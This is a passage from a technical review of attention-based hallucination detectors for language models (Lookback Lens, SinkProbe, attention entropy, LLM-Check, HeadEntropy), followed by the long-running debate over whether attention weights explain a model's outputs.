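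The best classifier for each reader had an AUC of about 0.81 to 0.84 on RAGTruth, with the smallest reader about 0.01 behind the best. Singh and colleagues compare this with 0.73 for ReDeEP, but that figure covers only answers by Llama-2-7B, while their own test mixes answers from six models. ReDeEP had already reached 0.82 on Llama-2-13B's answers. Singh and colleagues also trained their classifier on 10,563 RAGTruth examples and included an existing hallucination detector's score as a feature, so its AUC can't be attributed to the reader's internals alone.

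Singh and colleagues report that per-head attention and entropy features made up more than 88% of the total importance in one component of the classifier. This is not strong evidence for attention, because those features were also most of the classifier's inputs: 1,568 of 1,647, or 95%, for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen reader. A fair test would be to remove them and measure how far the AUC falls.

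Their near-perfect AUCs on another collection, HaluEval, may also be misleading. Chuang and colleagues had decided against using it because GPT-3.5 wrote its hallucinated examples, while the others came from elsewhere. A classifier could therefore learn to recognize the writer instead of the hallucination.

On LLM-AggreFact, which wasn't used in training, the AUC fell to between 0.73 and 0.77. Between six and nine of the signals reversed direction, so values that had suggested hallucination now suggested a sound answer. Singh and colleagues attribute this to document length, since they had cut the training documents to 1,200 characters and the new ones averaged about 3,000. They also report separate results for GPT-4 and five other writers, but their processed data didn't include who wrote each answer and they used artificial groups of 377 rows instead, so those results aren't reliable evidence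 about any particular writer.

The reader's attention can help check an answer against its source, but it can't show how the original model produced that answer. If GPT-4 guessed a name that happened to match the source, the reader might attend strongly to that name in the source even though GPT-4 had ignored it. Someone who only wants to catch false statements can accept this limitation.

### Neglecting the text and over-focusing within it

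A model can put little attention on the supplied facts overall and still put most of that attention on one of them. Two measures separate these cases. The fact mass is the total attention weight on all the supplied triples, and the path share is the fraction of that mass on the shortest path. In the following invented answers, the rest of the attention goes to the instructions, the first token and the model's own output.

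| Answer | Fact mass | Path share | Path score, whole input | Path score, triples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad reading | 0.60 | 50% | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| Over-focus | 0.60 | 90% | +0.08 | +0.80 |
| Neglect | 0.20 | 50% | −0.80 | 0.00 |
| Neglect and over-focus | 0.20 | 90% | −0.64 | +0.80 |

Lookback Lens would tend to separate the first two answers from the last two, as long as the missing attention went to the model's own output. It can't distinguish broad reading from over-focus. The path score computed over the triples alone identifies the over-focused answers but can't detect neglect. The version computed over the whole input is worse, because it gives the two neglectful answers the lowest scores, which are supposed to indicate the lowest risk. The two theories are compatible, but the same answer can look safe on one score and risky on the other.

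The evidence so far doesn't settle which failure is more common. Sun and colleagues' 77.5% fits the finding that errors occur even when a model attends to the right facts, but they explain it by information being lost afterwards, which doesn't involve overly narrow attention. Singh and colleagues come closest to combining the two ideas, since their classifier uses both attention to the source and its concentration. But they describe low entropy, meaning concentrated attention, as typical of hallucination, and elsewhere treat low entropy combined with strong attention to the source as a sign that the answer is well grounded. Entropy alone can't be used to distinguish concentration on the right sentence from concentration on the wrong one. For one of their readers, entropy was among the signals that reversed most sharply on new data.

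### A joint test

Testing both ideas would require a knowledge graph in which the correct path is known, and answers long enough for the model to attend to its own earlier output. The short film answers of Li and colleagues wouldn't work well. At the first generated token there is no earlier output, so A(new) is zero by convention and the lookback ratio is 1 in every head, wherever in the prompt the model attends. Full-sentence answers would avoid this problem if attention were measured at the step where the model chooses the name that answers the question.

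For each head, the program would record:

- the fact mass, leaving out the instructions and the first token
- the path share, divided by the path's share of the triples' tokens
- the mass on text the model has already written
- the number of tokens written so far

LUCID keeps a separate attention value for each retrieved entity and relation, so its records could supply much of this. Researchers could start with a classifier that uses only the token's position and the answer's length, then add the fact mass, the path share and the combination of the two, and measure how much each improves the AUC. They could take the same precautions as for the path score, such as using human labels and paths of equal length.

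If neglect causes errors, answers with a higher fact mass should be right more often than others with the same path share. If over-focus causes them, answers with a higher path share should be wrong more often than others with the same fact mass, and this effect should be strongest when the question requires facts outside the path. If right and wrong answers have much the same fact mass and path share, that would support Sun and colleagues' view that the model finds the information and then loses it. Researchers would then have to look beyond the attention weights for the cause.

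## Measuring concentration when the relevant tokens are unknown

Attention concentration can be measured without knowing which facts matter, by computing how evenly a head spreads its weights over all the tokens it can attend to. This works with any prompt, but equally concentrated attention gets the same result whether it went to the evidence, a misleading fact or a token with no content.

### Attention entropy

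Attention entropy, which is low for concentrated attention, has several forms. For weights p₁ to p_T on T tokens, the ordinary form, called Shannon entropy, is

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

The order-2 form, a member of the Rényi family of entropies, is the negative log of the summed squared weights:

H₂ = −ln Σ_i p_i²

Squaring makes small weights negligible, so H₂ depends mainly on the largest ones. For weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the squares sum to 0.52 and H₂ is 0.65. Four equal weights give 1.39, the maximum for four tokens. Raising *e* to the power of H₂ gives an effective number of tokens, which is 1.9 for the uneven weights and 4 for the equal ones.

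Neither formula contains any information about what the tokens are. Suppose two heads process the question "Who directed *Jaws*?", and each divides its attention among the same four tokens:

| Head | First token | directed_by | Spielberg | 1975 | H₂ | H₂ without first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 1.10 |

Head 1 concentrates on the answer and head 2 on an empty token at the start of the prompt, yet their entropies are identical. Leaving out the first token and rescaling the other weights makes the entropies differ. But if head 1 had put its 0.7 on "1975" instead of "Spielberg", neither of its entropy values would change.

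Entropy also depends on the length of the text, because its maximum is ln T. Some researchers subtract the entropy from this maximum and others divide the entropy by it, but neither adjustment makes texts of different lengths comparable. If a head put the uneven weights above on four tokens of a 400-token text and nothing on the rest, its entropy would still be 0.94. The distance from the maximum would rise from 0.45 to 5.05, and the ratio to the maximum would fall from 0.68 to 0.16. Both adjustments would make the head look far more concentrated in the longer text, although it divided its attention among four tokens in the same proportions.

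### Attention sinks

In many heads, the largest weight falls on an attention sink, most often the special token at the start of the prompt, which every later token can attend to.

Sinks probably form because each head's weights must sum to 1, even when no token has useful information for the head to copy. The first token usually has a small value vector, so weight placed there adds little to the head's output. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) describes earlier research arguing that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each layer blends information from different tokens, and if every head did this at full strength in dozens of layers, the tokens' vectors would become too similar to tell apart.

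Some recent models give a head another way to contribute almost nothing. OpenAI's gpt-oss models add a learned number to the denominator of each head's softmax, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than 1. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next multiplies the output of its softmax attention heads by a learned gate, which can shrink the output regardless of where the weights fall. Both designs reduce the need for a sink, so a detector that relies on sinks would need retesting on these models. With gpt-oss, a program would also have to rescale the weights to sum to 1 before computing entropy.

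### SinkProbe

Binkowski and colleagues built a detector called SinkProbe from the attention that each token receives. The sink score of token *i* in one head is the average weight that it gets from itself and all later tokens:

s_i = 1/(T − i + 1) × Σ_{u=i}^{T} A_{u,i}

A_{u,i} is the weight from token *u* to token *i*. The published formula divides by T − i, which is one less than the number of terms, so the last token's score is undefined. Anyone computing the score should therefore check the paper's code.

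For example, in the three-token text "Spielberg directed Jaws", "Spielberg" can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is 1. Suppose "directed" gives 0.80 to "Spielberg" and 0.20 to itself, while "Jaws" gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to the three words in order. The sink score of "Spielberg" is then (1 + 0.80 + 0.665)/3 = 0.82. "Directed" scores (0.20 + 0.245)/2 = 0.22, and "Jaws" scores 0.09.

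SinkProbe sorts each head's scores and keeps the *k* highest, discarding the tokens' identities and positions. With *k* = 2, this head contributes 0.82 and 0.22. A logistic regression then uses the values from all the heads to estimate the probability that the answer is hallucinated.

The researchers tested four models, with 3 billion to 12 billion parameters, on seven collections of general-knowledge, reading and maths questions. GPT-4.1 compared most of the answers with reference answers, and a program checked the answers for one of the maths collections. The researchers trained each detector on four-fifths of the answers and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times with a different fifth held out each time. The table shows the published AUCs for three of the models, averaged over the seven collections.

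| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3.5 | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Check attention score, untrained | 0.688 | 0.716 | 0.688 |
| Log-determinants | 0.781 | 0.803 | 0.793 |
| Attention eigenvalues | 0.765 | 0.799 | 0.781 |
| Laplacian eigenvalues | 0.778 | 0.809 | 0.813 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.783 | 0.822 | 0.826 |
| TOHA's topological features | 0.786 | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| SinkProbe | 0.799 | 0.831 | 0.830 |

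SinkProbe had the highest AUC in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and collection, but its typical lead was only about 1%, and most of its leads were smaller than the variation between the five rotations. The researchers also tried nine values of *k* and reported the best for each combination. Lookback Lens and TOHA have no such setting, so this choice favours SinkProbe slightly, which matters when the leads are so small. SinkProbe's very simple summary of attention therefore seems to do about as well as the more elaborate ones.

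Binkowski and colleagues trained a version with *k* = 10 and a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero, to see which values mattered. It kept between 1% and 4% of the values, or 38 to 510 of them. The other values may still be informative, because such a penalty also drops values that duplicate information already in the model.

The top-ranked token in each head was almost always in the prompt and was usually the special first token. Tokens ranked third or lower came more often from the answer, especially in maths problems. Most of the highest-ranked tokens were special tokens, spaces, punctuation and format markers.

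Some of the lower-ranked tokens may not be sinks in the usual sense. For example, if a head always attends to the token just before the current one, each token receives attention once, but the average for a token near the end covers very few positions. The second-last token scores 1/2, the one before it 1/3, and a token 100 places back about 0.01. Tokens at the end of the answer would rank highest for this head even though none of them keeps receiving attention.

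The researchers also looked at the sinks' value vectors. For Llama-3.2-3B, they compared the size of the attention outputs in hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers. In the middle layers, the difference peaked where the detector's coefficients were also largest. They conclude that SinkProbe relies mainly on sinks with unusually large value vectors, which affect the computation. The evidence is suggestive, but larger attention weights alone could also produce a larger output. The pattern did not hold in every layer, and Binkowski and colleagues stress that it does not show that sinks cause hallucinations.

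### LLM-Check and spectral detectors

Binkowski and colleagues argue that several older detectors partly measure sinks under other names. LLM-Check, from 2024, includes an attention score that needs no training. The score is the logarithm of the weight each token gives to itself, averaged over tokens and heads. In the example above, the self-weights are 1, 0.20 and 0.09, so the score is −1.34. LLM-Check reports lower scores in hallucinated text.

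The score is called a log-determinant because the product of a head's self-weights is the determinant of its table of weights. The table is square, with one row for each attending token and the self-weights on the diagonal. Every entry above the diagonal is zero because tokens cannot attend to later ones, and the determinant of such a table is the product of its diagonal entries.

A strong sink lowers this score by leaving less weight for the diagonal. If "Jaws" gave 0.90 to "Spielberg" and 0.05 to each of the other words, the average log would fall to −1.54. But it would fall by the same amount if the 0.90 went to "directed" or any other earlier token. The score therefore measures how much attention goes to earlier tokens, whether or not they are sinks.

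The connection to spectral detectors is much tighter. These treat attention as a network of links between tokens and compute eigenvalues, numbers that summarize a network's structure. One version uses the Laplacian, a table built by subtracting the attention weights from a diagonal table of the average attention that each token receives. Since this table also has only zeros above the diagonal, its eigenvalues are simply its diagonal entries:

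eigenvalue_i = s_i − A_{i,i}

Each eigenvalue is a token's sink score minus its self-weight. For "directed", that is 0.22 − 0.20 = 0.02. The eigenvalues of the attention table itself are the self-weights. A program can therefore compute the quantities that both spectral methods use with little more than averaging.

LLM-Check's untrained score has had uneven results. *HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) reports that the score's AUC was between 0.68 and 0.72 for three models on FAVA, a collection of passages in which people marked the errors. The paper's own detector links tokens that have strong attention between them and tracks the loops that form and disappear from layer to layer. It reached an AUC of 0.82 to 0.83 with its best set of features but, unlike LLM-Check, it needs labelled answers for training.

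### Does concentration go with right or wrong answers?

A trained classifier can have a high AUC without showing whether concentration indicates a correct answer or a hallucination, because it can give positive coefficients to some heads and negative ones to others. SinkProbe's published importance scores sum the absolute values of the coefficients, which discards their signs. Its results therefore do not establish that stronger sinks accompany hallucination. A better test specifies in advance whether higher concentration should predict hallucination, or compares the average attention in right and wrong answers.

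Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* that spread-out attention would be associated with wrong answers. Their score, HeadEntropy, is 1 − Σ p_i², averaged over tokens and heads. For each set of weights, 1 − Σ p_i² equals 1 − exp(−H₂), so it increases with the order-2 entropy H₂. The uneven weights from the earlier example give 0.48, and four equal weights give 0.75.

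This quantity also describes how easily a head's weights can change. The derivative of each weight with respect to its own match score is p_i(1 − p_i), and these derivatives add up to 1 − Σ p_i² over all the tokens. When one token has nearly all the weight, a small change in the scores barely changes the weights. The researchers reasoned that training settles the attention patterns behind facts a model has learnt, so unsettled, spread-out patterns when it answers suggest that it is guessing.

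They tested this on five versions of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, saved at different points in training. Between each version and the next, they identified the trivia questions whose correct answers had gained the most probability. HeadEntropy fell on these questions relative to the others, as the theory predicts, but only by 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1. A head that puts all its weight on an empty first token would also count as settled, even if it contributed nothing to the answer.

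Across five models and five collections of questions, HeadEntropy had an average AUC of 0.736 without training. LLM-Check's attention score was the next best untrained method, at 0.685. HeadEntropy's AUC varied widely between models. It was 0.80 to 0.82 on three Qwen3 models and 0.733 on Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.536 on Llama-3.1-8B.

Response length could explain part of this pattern. The Qwen3 and Gemma models wrote out their reasoning before answering, while Llama did not. Ostmeier and colleagues stopped every response at 768 tokens and removed the cut-off responses from the training data only. In the evaluation, a response cut off before giving its answer would count as wrong. It would also be long, so its attention could spread over more tokens. On medical questions, two of the Qwen3 models averaged more than 500 tokens of reasoning, so many responses may have reached the limit. None of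 the nine methods compared uses length alone.

van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, reports the opposite direction. His measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a head's weights from a perfectly even spread, which equals ln T − H. A high value means concentrated attention. Wrong answers tended to have higher values, and the gap grew from the 90th to the 99th percentile of each answer's values. It came mostly from moments of extreme concentration, with little difference in typical attention.

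A classifier trained on the average divergence in each head had AUCs of about 0.84 on trivia questions, 0.78 to 0.80 on questions that require combining information from several documents, and 0.77 to 0.95 on maths problems. Van Dijk also tested the lengths of the prompt and the answer. These predicted correctness poorly on trivia questions, so length is unlikely to explain the classifier's performance there.

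However, Van Dijk warns that high divergence in a particular head does not imply a wrong answer. Removing the 50 heads with the largest coefficients raised the AUC slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872, so many heads must carry overlapping information. Attention measured only while the model processed the question, before it generated anything, gave an AUC of 0.767, so part of the signal may reflect which questions are hard.

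He also suggests that the signal lies mainly in names and other factual words, but he has too little evidence to locate it. Named entities made up 73% of the most concentrated 1% of words, compared with 67% of all the words. The analysis covered 1,445 words, so the top 1% would hold only about 15.

### Changes in entropy during an answer

A single average can hide how attention changes as a model works towards an answer. In *Stop When Further Reasoning Won't Help*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on maths problems and found that attention became more concentrated when the model first reached a correct intermediate answer. They measured the entropy of attention from a window of 32 tokens to the whole text in the last four layers, and divided it by its maximum. In more than 70% of cases, entropy at the correct answer was at least 10% lower than it had been a fifth of the way to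 that answer. Fewer than half of the measurements between those two points showed a drop that large.

Dividing by the maximum would make the score drift down gradually as the text grew, but this could not easily produce a sudden fall at the end. A more serious concern is that the last reading came where the model had finished a line of thought, while the earlier ones came at fixed fractions of the way through. Entropy might fall at the end of any line of thought, right or wrong. The analysis included only problems, 274 in all, that the model eventually answered correctly, so it cannot show whether entropy also falls when a model settles on a wrong answer.

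The method used the drop in entropy, together with the model's confidence, to decide when Qwen3-8B should stop reasoning. Accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points and the model wrote about 40% fewer tokens. The method also steered the model towards its current answer or told it to try a different approach, so the gain cannot be credited to entropy alone.

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared attention entropy in right and wrong answers. It tracked entropy at up to 101 evenly spaced points in each response as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered multiple-choice questions on science, maths and logic. On the science questions, entropy dropped more clearly near the end of correct answers, which fits the finding of Li, Qin and colleagues. But average entropy differed only modestly between right and wrong answers. The more reliable difference was that entropy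 varied more within wrong answers. This was statistically significant in a lower and an upper layer on all three sets of questions, and in a middle layer on maths and logic.

Response length could also affect variability. If a prompt has 100 tokens and the response adds 400, the maximum entropy rises from ln 100 = 4.6 to ln 500 = 6.2 by the end. A longer response can therefore show more variation simply because it adds more tokens. Sampling the same number of points from each response doesn't remove this effect. The study reports no AUC for variability, so we don't know how well variability detects hallucinations.

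The table sets out how these four studies measured concentration and what they found.

| Study | Model | Task | Tokens counted | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostmeier and colleagues | Qwen3 (three sizes), Gemma-4-12B, Llama-3.1-8B | Trivia, multi-document, medical, fact-checking and maths questions | All tokens so far, for each head | Spread-out attention goes with wrong answers, barely so in Llama |
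| van Dijk | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B | Trivia, common misconceptions, multi-document and maths questions | All tokens so far, for each head | Extreme concentration goes with wrong answers |
| Li, Qin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Maths | All tokens so far, from a 32-token window, last four layers | Attention concentrates on reaching a right answer; no wrong answers for comparison |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Science, maths and logic | All tokens so far, after averaging the heads in a layer | Entropy varies more in wrong answers; its level differs little |

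### Why the directions disagree

As in Lookback Lens, different heads can carry opposite signals. Suppose that in right answers head 1 has an entropy of 0.65 and head 2 has 1.39, and that in wrong answers the values are swapped. Each head separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but their average entropy is 1.02 in both cases. Something similar may happen in Llama-3.1-8B, where the untrained average of HeadEntropy was close to chance but a classifier that weighted each head separately reached 0.879 on trivia questions. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) also found clear differences in the entropy of individual heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and weaker ones in Mistral-7B.

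The directions the classifier learnt for each head were apparently specific to the kind of question. When Ostmeier and colleagues trained it on one collection of questions and tested it on another, its AUC fell from 0.867 to about 0.74, no better than the untrained average.

It also matters whether attention weights are averaged across heads before entropy is computed. If one head puts all its weight on "Spielberg" and another puts all its weight on "Jaws", each head has an entropy of zero. Averaging their weights first, as Wang and colleagues do, gives each word a weight of 0.5, and the entropy becomes 0.69. Their measure therefore rises when heads attend to different words, even if each head is fully concentrated. HeadEntropy and van Dijk's divergence are unaffected by such differences between heads.

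The prompt may have the largest effect on how well attention entropy detects hallucination. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) measured this entropy at the last token in three models. On HaluEval's questions, where the prompt includes a passage of evidence, entropy in the first layer had an AUC between 0.866 and 0.941. On three datasets without such a passage, the best AUC among the layers tested ranged from 0.489 to 0.774. The paper's explanation is that a supported answer gives the model a definite passage to attend to. This is plausible, though any difference in writing style between HaluEval's sound and hallucinated answers could also contribute.

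Without evidence in the prompt, concentrated attention may mean that a head is attending to the key name in the question, or that it has found no relevant token and is attending to a sink. Spread-out attention may mean that the model is combining several facts or that it is guessing. Even across whole models, attention concentration is only weakly related to error. *$S^3$* (2026) compared four variants of Qwen3-30B-A3B and found that those with more spread-out attention gave more wrong answers to factual questions, but error rates ranged only from 78.7% to 81.3%.

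These results don't support the idea that concentration is a general sign of error. The path score's link with hallucination could still be real in GraphRAG, where the prompt always contains the evidence, but entropy can't confirm it. Researchers could add entropy over the supplied triples, excluding sinks, to the joint test of fact mass and path share. If concentration itself were harmful, low entropy should predict error whether or not the favoured triple was on the path. If only concentration on the wrong fact were harmful, low entropy should predict error when the favoured triple was off the path and success when it was on it.

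## The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output

Even a reliable correlation between concentrated attention and error would not show that the attention caused the error. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. The first experiments used small text classifiers built on recurrent networks, so it is unclear how far their results apply to current language models.

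A recurrent network reads a text word by word, updating a running summary. Most of these classifiers used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so the vector it produces for each word can reflect the whole text. A single attention layer then averaged the word vectors, using weights that sum to 1, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive. Each text had only one set of weights, so it was easy to highlight the heavily weighted words and present them as the model's reasons.

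### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The other two measures were the gradient, which is how much the prediction responds to a tiny change in a word's input, and leave-one-out importance, which is how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. Jain and Wallace ranked the words in each text by each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on only half the pairs. The table gives average τ values for some of the tasks, with a range where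 the two classes differed.

| Task | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradient, no mixing of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Two-fact puzzles (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

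For film reviews, a τ of 0.37 means that attention and the gradient ranked about 68% of word pairs in the same order. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, that share rose to about 83%.

Long texts contain many unimportant words, which are ranked more or less at random, and this lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that the gradient and leave-one-out rankings, which should suffer from the same noise, agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. A deeper objection, from later work described by Chaszczewicz (2023) in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, is that checking attention against another measure assumes that the other measure is nearly right. That work found little correlation among a range of importance measures.

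Jain and Wallace tested whether changing the attention weights changed the prediction. They shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts this change was tiny, even when one word had originally received most of the weight. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but moved the classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the alternative weights shifted the emphasis from "waste" to "was", but the output remained 0.01, which is strongly negative.

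Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. The final layer in effect gives each word vector a score, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of the scores. Here is an invented example for the phrase "what a waste":

| Word | Score after an LSTM | Score of the word alone | Original weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what | −4.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| a | −5.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
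| waste | −4.5 | −5.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

The LSTM has spread the negative signal from "waste" to the neighbouring words, so both sets of weights give an average score of −4.5, or a 1% probability that the review is positive. If each word is scored alone, moving the weights raises the average from about −4.5 to 0 and the probability from 1% to 50%.

Predictions did depend on the weights in some cases. When a hospital record led the model to predict diabetes, changing the weights often changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in such records are decisive.

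### Removing the most heavily weighted parts

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that the weights rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier changed its choice among five or ten categories.

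Removing the item with the largest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random item, but the difference was often close to zero, even when one weight was larger than the other by 0.4. In classifiers that attended to whole sentences after a recurrent encoder, the decision stayed the same after either removal for 84% to 90% of documents, although most documents had only about ten sentences or fewer. Repeated information within documents probably explains some of this. If several sentences in a question mention sport, the classifier can lose any one of them and still label the question correctly.

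Serrano and Smith therefore also removed attention weights one at a time, starting from the top of a ranking, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention usually beat a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight did better. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In ten of them, it needed fewer for more than half of the test documents. In some models, the decision changed only after most of the weights, including many tiny ones, had been removed.

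The result depended heavily on how much the encoder mixed the words. Decisions changed sooner when each vector drew only on the two words on either side, and much sooner with no encoder at all. Without an encoder, attention generally ranked items about as well as the gradient, or better. This agrees with what Jain and Wallace found for their simple encoder. It suggests that much of the problem comes from treating a weight on a mixed vector as a weight on a word.

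### The case for attention

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's finding of weak correlations but rejected their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, after training, without asking whether any model would compute them. Such alternatives are unsurprising because an average film review in the data has 179 tokens, which leaves 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve.

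Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the classifiers needed attention. They trained versions that gave every word the same weight and compared them with the learnt-weight versions on F1, which here combines precision and recall for the positive class. On two news tasks, equal weights scored 0.960 and 0.934, while learnt weights scored 0.964 and 0.942. Researchers can learn little about attention in general by shuffling weights that barely matter, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these tasks. On diabetes records, learnt weights clearly helped, raising F1 from 0.706 to 0.775.

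They then trained eight more models from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary from that change alone. On short film-review sentences (SST), the weights were surprisingly stable. For patients without diabetes, the weights differed widely between models, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for these patients less remarkable.

For a fairer search, they trained a second LSTM to imitate the first one's predictions on every text while giving its words different weights. For each text, training minimized

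loss = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

Here *a* is the imitating model and *b* is the original. TVD measures how much their predictions ŷ differ, KL measures how much their attention weights α differ, and λ sets how strongly training rewards attention weights that differ from the original's.

The results differed between datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured the final difference in weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of about 0.69. On diabetes records, a divergence of 0.65 reduced F1 from 0.775 to 0.690, so the model could not change its weights that much without losing accuracy. On IMDb reviews, F1 was 0.905 at a divergence of 0.62, compared with 0.902 for the original model, and it was still 0.888 at a divergence of 0.69. The fairer search therefore largely supports Jain and Wallace on film reviews, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that such results should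 make researchers cautious about treating attention as the only faithful explanation.

Their last test is the best support for attention as an explanation. They built a simple network that processes each word separately and fixed its attention weights to those of either the original LSTM or the imitator. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
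|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learnt by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitator | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights worked better than those the simple network learnt itself, so they can't be arbitrary. They pick out words that are informative on their own. The imitator's weights were worse than equal weights on both film-review tasks. They were not worse on the anaemia task, perhaps because a few words strongly indicate the condition, which made it hard for the imitator's weights to differ much from the original ones.

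This test shows that the weights are useful to another model, not that they describe the model they came from. The IMDb imitator scored 0.905 with the same weights that gave the simple network only 0.700. Its LSTM can copy information about "waste" into the vector for "was", and the model can then attend to "was". The weights would correctly show which vector the model used but would mislead a reader about which word mattered.

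Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only one. Suppose a prompt contains the triple (Jaws, directed_by, Steven Spielberg) twice, and an attention head copies the name from the first occurrence. The head could have copied it from the second and led to the same answer, but it still used the first. However, the second occurrence rules out the stronger claim that the model would have answered differently without attending to the first.

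Jain and Wallace want an explanation to support that stronger claim. They allow that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, but hold that a model should then highlight all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that requiring a unique explanation is reasonable if the aim is to understand exactly which inputs are responsible for an output, but they reject the requirement for looser kinds of explanation. Much of the dispute is therefore about what an explanation is supposed to do.

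### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output, from plausible ones, which convince a human reader. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and they warn that this may be the worst case when, for example, a judge relies on a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

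They illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust predictions with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model works. Later work showed that developers can also create misleading plausibility on purpose, by making a model's attention look innocuous without changing its predictions.

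Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against using human judgments or correct answers to test faithfulness. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer may well look strange, because it has to show what the model actually did. They also think it is unproductive to ask whether a method is faithful, yes or no. Every explanation simplifies the model, so critics can always find a counterexample. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

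In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) reviewed the debate. According to a later summary, they concluded that whether attention explains a model's output depends heavily on the task. In studies mentioned in that summary, attention reliably showed how models handle grammar.

### The mathematics of a one-layer model

That summary comes from Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, who approached the question through algebra. They studied a classifier with one layer of several attention heads, followed by a linear layer. For a single head, the gradient of the output with respect to token *t* is

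α_t × [W_vᵀW_ℓᵀ + (1/√d) · W_ℓ(v_t − v̄) · W_kᵀq]

Here α_t is the token's attention weight, v_t its value vector, v̄ the head's weighted average of the value vectors, and q the query. W_v and W_k are the matrices that produce values and keys, W_ℓ is the final layer, and *d* is the number of entries in a key. The first term in the brackets covers changes in the information the token supplies, and the second covers changes in how much attention it gets.

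The whole expression is multiplied by α_t, which explains why attention and gradients agree to some extent in simple models. But the terms in brackets determine whether the token raises or lowers the prediction, and how strongly. An attention weight can't show the direction because it is never negative. If the final layer maps a token's value vector to zero (W_ℓv_t = 0), the token contributes nothing directly to the output, however large its weight.

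The researchers derived a similar result for LIME, a method that deletes random sets of words and fits a simple formula to the changes in the output. A word's LIME score is roughly proportional to W_ℓ(α_t v_t − α_h v_h), where *h* marks the blank token that replaces the word, so LIME measures how much more the word contributes than a blank would.

For example, suppose "popular" has a weight of 0.5 and W_ℓv_t is 0.1, while "questionable" has a weight of 0.3 and W_ℓv_t is −2. Their contributions are 0.05 and −0.6. Attention ranks "popular" first, although "questionable" has 12 times the effect, in the opposite direction. In a real sentence that Lopardo and colleagues analysed, attention similarly ranked "popular" as the most important word, but neither LIME nor any of the gradient methods did.

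The formulas are exact or close approximations only for this small model, which has no feed-forward networks or skip connections (links that carry a token's vector past a layer unchanged). Lopardo and colleagues warn that the relationship between attention and gradients may not hold in deeper models.

### Which objections apply to transformers

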